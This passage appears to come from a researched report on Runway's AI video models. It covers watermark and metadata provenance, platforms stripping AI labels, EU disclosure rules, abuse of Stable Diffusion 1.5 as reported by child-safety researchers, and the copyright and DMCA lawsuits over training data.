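A watermark is a signal in the pixels or sound, too faint for people to notice and designed to survive screenshots and re-recording. It holds very little information but can point to a fuller record stored elsewhere. Attackers can sometimes remove or forge it. OpenAI uses both watermarks and metadata where it can, because metadata carries more detail and a watermark is more likely to survive.

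It is unclear whether Runway does the same. Ghadiyaram's 2024 post described the company's use of C2PA as "adding invisible watermarks" to each output, which would leave evidence of its origin in the metadata. However, watermarks and metadata are separate techniques, and Runway's safety page and its 2026 study mention only C2PA. A screen recording of a Runway clip would not carry over the metadata, so its origin could be identified only if Runway also uses a watermark and someone has the right detector.

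### What platforms and the law do with the record

A label helps viewers only if the site where they watch the clip keeps and displays it. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video carrying the marker to eight large social platforms, and all eight stripped the marker. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

Larger audits found similar gaps. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts in 2025 and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI content. In March 2026 it posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and labelling was again inconsistent. One reason is that platforms look for different signals. IPTC, a standards body for news media, noted that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta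 wrote its label in a format those sites weren't reading. Neither Indicator audit page names Runway, but Runway's C2PA records have to pass through the same platforms.

Even a visible label may not undo all the harm. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants AI videos with clear disclosure, then showed everyone real videos. Those who had seen the AI videos doubted the real ones more and had less confidence in their own judgement.

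California's AI Transparency Act and the EU's AI Act both require disclosure of AI-generated media. Article 50(2) of the EU law requires providers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for those already on the market. The later date would apply to Gen-4.5, which came out in 2025. Runway almost certainly counts as a provider because it sells its service worldwide under its own name. Customers who use its tools professionally to make deepfakes have a separate duty to disclose them.

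The European Commission says the marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which asks for other layers of marking as well as signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). OpenAI, Google and the video company Synthesia have signed. Runway was not on the Commission's list of signatories on 18 November 2026. Its absence doesn't put it in breach, but it has to convince national authorities that its own measures are adequate. Metadata alone would be hard to defend as robust, because a screen recording of a video doesn't preserve it.

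The same package of amendments bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* says they may sell a system only if it has adequate technical safeguards against such material. The quality of Runway's filters is therefore now a matter of law in Europe as well as company policy.

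### Abuse of Stable Diffusion 1.5

None of these controls applies to Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights Runway published in 2022. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an open dataset listing about five billion web images that was used to train Stable Diffusion and similar models. 404 Media reported more than 3,000 suspected items and said outside experts had confirmed about a third. LAION withdrew the dataset at once and, in August 2024, released a version with more than 2,000 links removed.

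It is uncertain how much those images contributed to the model's abilities. They were a tiny share of the list, and the core of Stable Diffusion's training data was a smaller selection from it. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes a 2023 report by the Stanford group and Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, which found that some offenders were training open models further on real abuse images to make new pictures of particular victims. Cleaning the original dataset would not have prevented that.

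Strong evidence links version 1.5 itself to abuse. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the Stanford researchers called an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery". IEEE Spectrum identified version 1.5 as particularly implicated in abuse material. It also reported more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in a single month of 2024, though that figure doesn't show how many people downloaded the model or how many of the downloads were for abuse.

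Runway removed the model from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, calling this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained." David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway about the model's availability days earlier. The IEEE Spectrum article presents the removal as an apparent response to its writers' questions. The timing fits that account but doesn't rule out Runway's. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down, and Stability AI said it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5.

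At the time of the removal, the model-sharing site Civitai still offered version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse. In November 2024, a case study of Thorn's work published by Partnership on AI (2024) reported that people were still using version 1.5 to generate abuse material.

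## Training data and the copyright suits

At least five US lawsuits accuse Runway of using other people's work without permission. Two concern Stable Diffusion, the image generator that Runway helped create. In the other three, YouTube creators allege that Runway downloaded their videos to train Gen-3, its 2024 video model. So far, the judges have ruled only on whether claims may go ahead, not on whether Runway broke the law.

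### The artists' case over Stable Diffusion

In January 2023 Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, the image-generation company Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt. The court dismissed part of the complaint in October 2023 but let the artists rewrite it. They then added Runway as a defendant, alleging that it had helped train Stable Diffusion and had distributed the model, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*.

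Part of their claim is that Runway copied their art during training. Anyone who trains a model on the LAION lists must download the images the lists link to. In *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant Runway AI, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the artists allege that Runway downloaded billions of images this way and trained version 1.5 between April and October 2022. They also argue that the model's weights are a copy of their art, or at least a work derived from it. If so, Runway distributed their art whenever someone downloaded the model.

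To support this, the artists quote Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, who said his team had squeezed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a file of only two gigabytes, from which the model could reproduce any one of them. That can't be literally true, because two gigabytes divided among the 5.85 billion images listed in LAION-5B is less than three bits per image, too little to store every picture. The file could still hold enough detail to reproduce some of them, but the artists will need evidence that these include their own work.

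Runway asked the court to dismiss the claims based on the weights, but not the claim about copying during training. The artists called the omission a concession, but a defendant can usually still contest such a claim later. Runway also argued that Mostaque worked for a different company, so his remarks couldn't support a case against Runway. The court rejected that argument in August 2024, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024).

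The August ruling let the artists pursue claims that Runway infringed their copyrights directly and induced others to do so. Judge William Orrick held that the model might contain their works as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", and that this change of form did not defeat the claim at that stage. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the artists still have to prove that the model contains their work. Orrick dismissed their unjust enrichment claims but allowed them to try again. The artists later dropped their claims about copyright notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

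By January 2026 Runway had given the artists almost 23,000 documents and more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B data, according to the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). At 200 bytes per entry, the dataset's web addresses and captions would take up only about 1.2 terabytes, so the data probably includes many downloaded images. That would support the allegation that Runway copied images, but it wouldn't show whether Runway used them to train version 1.5.

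The next major step is summary judgment, when a judge can decide claims without a trial if the important facts aren't in dispute. Orrick moved the summary judgment hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. He could then rule on fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and how the copying affects the market for the work.

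### EVOX's car photographs

EVOX Productions, a California company that photographs cars, sued Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt in July 2026 over about 104,000 pictures. Its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) alleges infringement through the copying of its photographs for training, the images the model generates, and unauthorised distribution. EVOX also accuses the defendants of contributing to infringement by others and of violating the DMCA's rules on copyright information, such as the "©EVOX IMAGES" mark on its pictures.

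EVOX may have a better answer to a fair use defence than an artist who has never sold licences. It already licenses its car photographs to dealers and to websites such as Kelley Blue Book, and it says it has invested more than $54 million in the collection. It can therefore point to an existing market that AI-generated car pictures might damage. It would still need evidence that customers use AI-generated pictures instead of its photographs.

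On 12 October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the claims. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) sets out Stability AI's arguments and reports that the other two companies made similar ones. Stability AI argues that training was fair use, that users, not the company, generate the images, and that EVOX is trying to own a photographic "look", with its white background, lighting and camera height. Copyright protects a particular photograph but not the general idea of photographing cars against white, so EVOX's claim about generated images will be stronger if it can show near-copies of specific pictures.

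Stability AI also says EVOX sued too late, because both Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022, more than three years before the suit. That argument depends partly on whether the limitations period began then or when EVOX discovered that the datasets included its photographs. The argument is weaker against any claim over Runway's distribution of the model, because Runway kept version 1.5 on Hugging Face until August 2024, less than two years before EVOX sued.

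Runway adds that it did not train the model. Valenzuela's 2022 message thanking Stability AI for donated computing power suggests that Runway had some part in the training, but it doesn't show who ran it. Even if Runway proves that it didn't train the model, it will still have to defend publishing the weights. The defendants have given notice of a hearing on 11 January 2027.

### The leaked list of YouTube videos

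The public dispute over Runway's video models began in July 2024, when 404 Media reported that Runway had secretly trained a video generator on thousands of videos from popular YouTube creators and brands, and on pirated films. 404 Media linked to a leaked spreadsheet, which Werdmuller (2024) described in *Runway Ripped Off YouTube Creators* as a fairly clear list of YouTube channels and individual videos.

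David Vance Gardner, a YouTube creator from Los Angeles County, relies on this reporting in his *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Runway. He cites a former employee's account that the company downloaded videos with automated tools and used software to avoid detection. He also alleges that Runway has described its training data only in general terms and that its chief executive has refused to say which videos it used.

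Gardner also cites a figure of 15 million downloaded videos from a 2025 report in The Atlantic, but that total covers several companies and doesn't show how many videos Runway took. The spreadsheet is more direct evidence, and the former employee's account helps explain it. But a channel could be on the list without Runway having downloaded its videos, and Runway could have downloaded videos without training on them. Runway's records could settle both points, and plaintiffs can demand them if a case goes ahead.

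### Three suits in two courts

Creators filed three proposed class actions in February 2026. Ace Cam, which does business as Random Golf Club, sued on 18 February, and Gardner sued on 23 February. Businessing, the company behind Ali Spagnola's comedy, music and fitness channel, sued on 27 February.

The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Consolidate Actions* (2026), dated 27 March, combined only the Ace Cam and Businessing suits, both of which were in federal court in New York before Judge Lewis Kaplan. Gardner filed in the Central District of California, where the case went to Judge Dolly Gee, according to Law360's *David Vance Gardner v. Runway AI, Inc* (2026). Court records contradict AI Law Wiki's *Businessing LLC v Runway AI Inc*, which places Businessing's suit in California and says the court combined all three cases.

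Under Kaplan's order, Gardner's suit would become part of the New York case if the suit moved to that court and nobody objected. At the end of August, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still listed the suit separately.

### Why the creators are suing over a digital lock

All three suits make an anti-circumvention claim under section 1201 of the DMCA, accusing Runway of bypassing a technical lock on copyrighted works. In the United States, owners generally must register a copyright before they can sue for ordinary infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kaplan* points out that a DMCA claim doesn't require registration but still offers damages set by statute. This is a considerable advantage for people who have uploaded hundreds of videos and may never have registered any.

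But the creators have to show that YouTube's lock legally counts as an access control. In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, a ruling in a similar case about music, Hellerstein (2026) wrote that a plaintiff must allege that a technological measure "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work and that the defendant circumvented it. A measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, people need information, a process or a treatment authorised by the copyright owner to get at the work. Circumventing it means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, removing or disabling the measure, without the owner's authority.

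Section 1201 makes it illegal to bypass a measure that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying. It does forbid supplying other people with tools designed to defeat either kind. If YouTube's protection only prevents copying, a company would not have violated section 1201 by bypassing it to build its own dataset. The owners of the videos could still sue for infringement, but they would then need registered copyrights and would have to overcome a fair use defence.

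Most of the argument is about YouTube's "rolling cipher", which the record companies in Hellerstein's case describe as encryption that stops outside programs from downloading media files directly. Because anyone can watch a public YouTube video for free, AI companies argue that viewers already have access and that the cipher only stops them from keeping a copy.

The creators reply that YouTube gives viewers access to a stream, not to the underlying file. Gardner notes that even paying subscribers' downloads play only inside YouTube's app, and for no more than 29 days offline. The record companies compare the cipher to the encryption on DVDs. A DVD buyer may watch the disc on a licensed player, but courts have held that breaking its encryption still violates the access rule.

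The DVD comparison shows that permission to watch something doesn't necessarily include permission to decrypt it. A DVD player needs a key to show the film at all. The comparison is a good one if YouTube's cipher similarly controls ordinary playback, but the AI companies have the better argument if it only hinders saving the file.

A 2026 ruling about Google's search results gives the plaintiffs some support. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court classified SearchGuard, Google's defence against automated scraping, as an access control because it blocks people from reaching content but doesn't control what they do with it afterwards. Runway could argue that YouTube's cipher lets people reach content but controls what they do with it.

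### How courts have ruled

In early November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the New York suit against Runway. The judge found the creators' allegations sufficient for the case to continue, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. The ruling does not establish that Runway downloaded their videos, and Runway can still challenge the evidence.

In a similar ruling in April, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the record companies' claim against Udio, an AI music generator that they accuse of copying songs from YouTube. He left open whether YouTube's rolling cipher controls access, because the complaint didn't explain in enough detail how it works. He told the parties they could return to the question once they had evidence.

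In August Judge Saylor let record companies add a claim of this kind against Suno, another music generator. Suno had objected that YouTube's measure prevents copying but doesn't control access, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026). The same month, a judge ruled that Snap had to face creators' claims that it scraped YouTube videos to train video generators, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports.

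ByteDance and Apple failed in similar attempts in October. The judge in ByteDance's case found it plausible that the company had harmed the creators and circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Apple had argued that the creators were suing under the wrong part of the DMCA, but MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reports that they can proceed with a scraping claim.

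These decisions make it less likely that Runway can end the cases against it early. They are less useful for predicting who will win, because the judges were deciding only whether the claims were plausible. An appeal by the company Yout, which sued the record industry's trade association and lost in 2022, could matter more. The appeal was still pending in April 2026 and, according to Hellerstein, raises questions relevant to the Udio dispute. The appeals court also covers New York, so its ruling would bind the judge in the creators' case against Runway.

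One ruling reached the opposite result, but it involved a much weaker barrier. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of ignoring robots.txt, a file that site owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from parts of a website. In December 2025 Judge Stein held that this did not violate the DMCA's anti-circumvention rules, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (2025). A program can ignore robots.txt without decrypting or disabling anything, whereas the plaintiffs in the YouTube cases say downloaders have to defeat a working technical barrier.

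The Ziff Davis decision is a bigger problem for Gardner than for the record companies. His complaint doesn't name the rolling cipher. It describes streaming-only access and controls on downloading, but also counts YouTube's terms of service as a technological measure. Those terms are a contract and, like robots.txt, can't stop a program from downloading a file. Gardner would do better to focus on the technical controls.

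### Fair use and possible damages

It is unsettled whether fair use applies to a section 1201 claim, although Rulta's *How AI Companies Broke Into YouTube and What It Means for Creators* tells creators that it doesn't. Appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement to be illegal. If it must, Runway could argue that training was fair use, so there was no infringement for the circumvention to be connected to. If it need not, bypassing the lock could be illegal even if everything Runway did with the videos afterwards was lawful. The judge in Reddit's case against SerpApi avoided choosing between these views by finding that Reddit's claim met the stricter one.

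The amount of money at stake depends on how a court counts violations. Rulta gives the maximum as $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Businessing says Runway took more than 1,200 of its videos, according to AI Law Wiki. If each download counted once, the maximum for 1,200 videos would be

$$1{,}200 \times \$2{,}500 = \$3 \text{ million}$$

These are proposed class actions, and Gardner estimates that his class has more than a million members. With one violation for each of a million people, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, about eight times what Runway raised in February 2026. Gardner wants every extraction or use of a video to count as a separate violation, which would raise the total further. A court would first have to agree that so many people's claims belong in one case, and it could then award much less than the maximum.

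Gardner also argues that Runway could have asked for permission. YouTube now has a setting, off by default, that lets creators allow outside companies to train AI on their videos, either by naming them or by giving broader approval. Gardner doesn't say in his complaint when YouTube introduced the setting, so it is unclear whether Runway could have used it before releasing Gen-3 in 2024. Even without it, Runway could have approached channel owners directly, though negotiating with thousands of them would have been slow and expensive.
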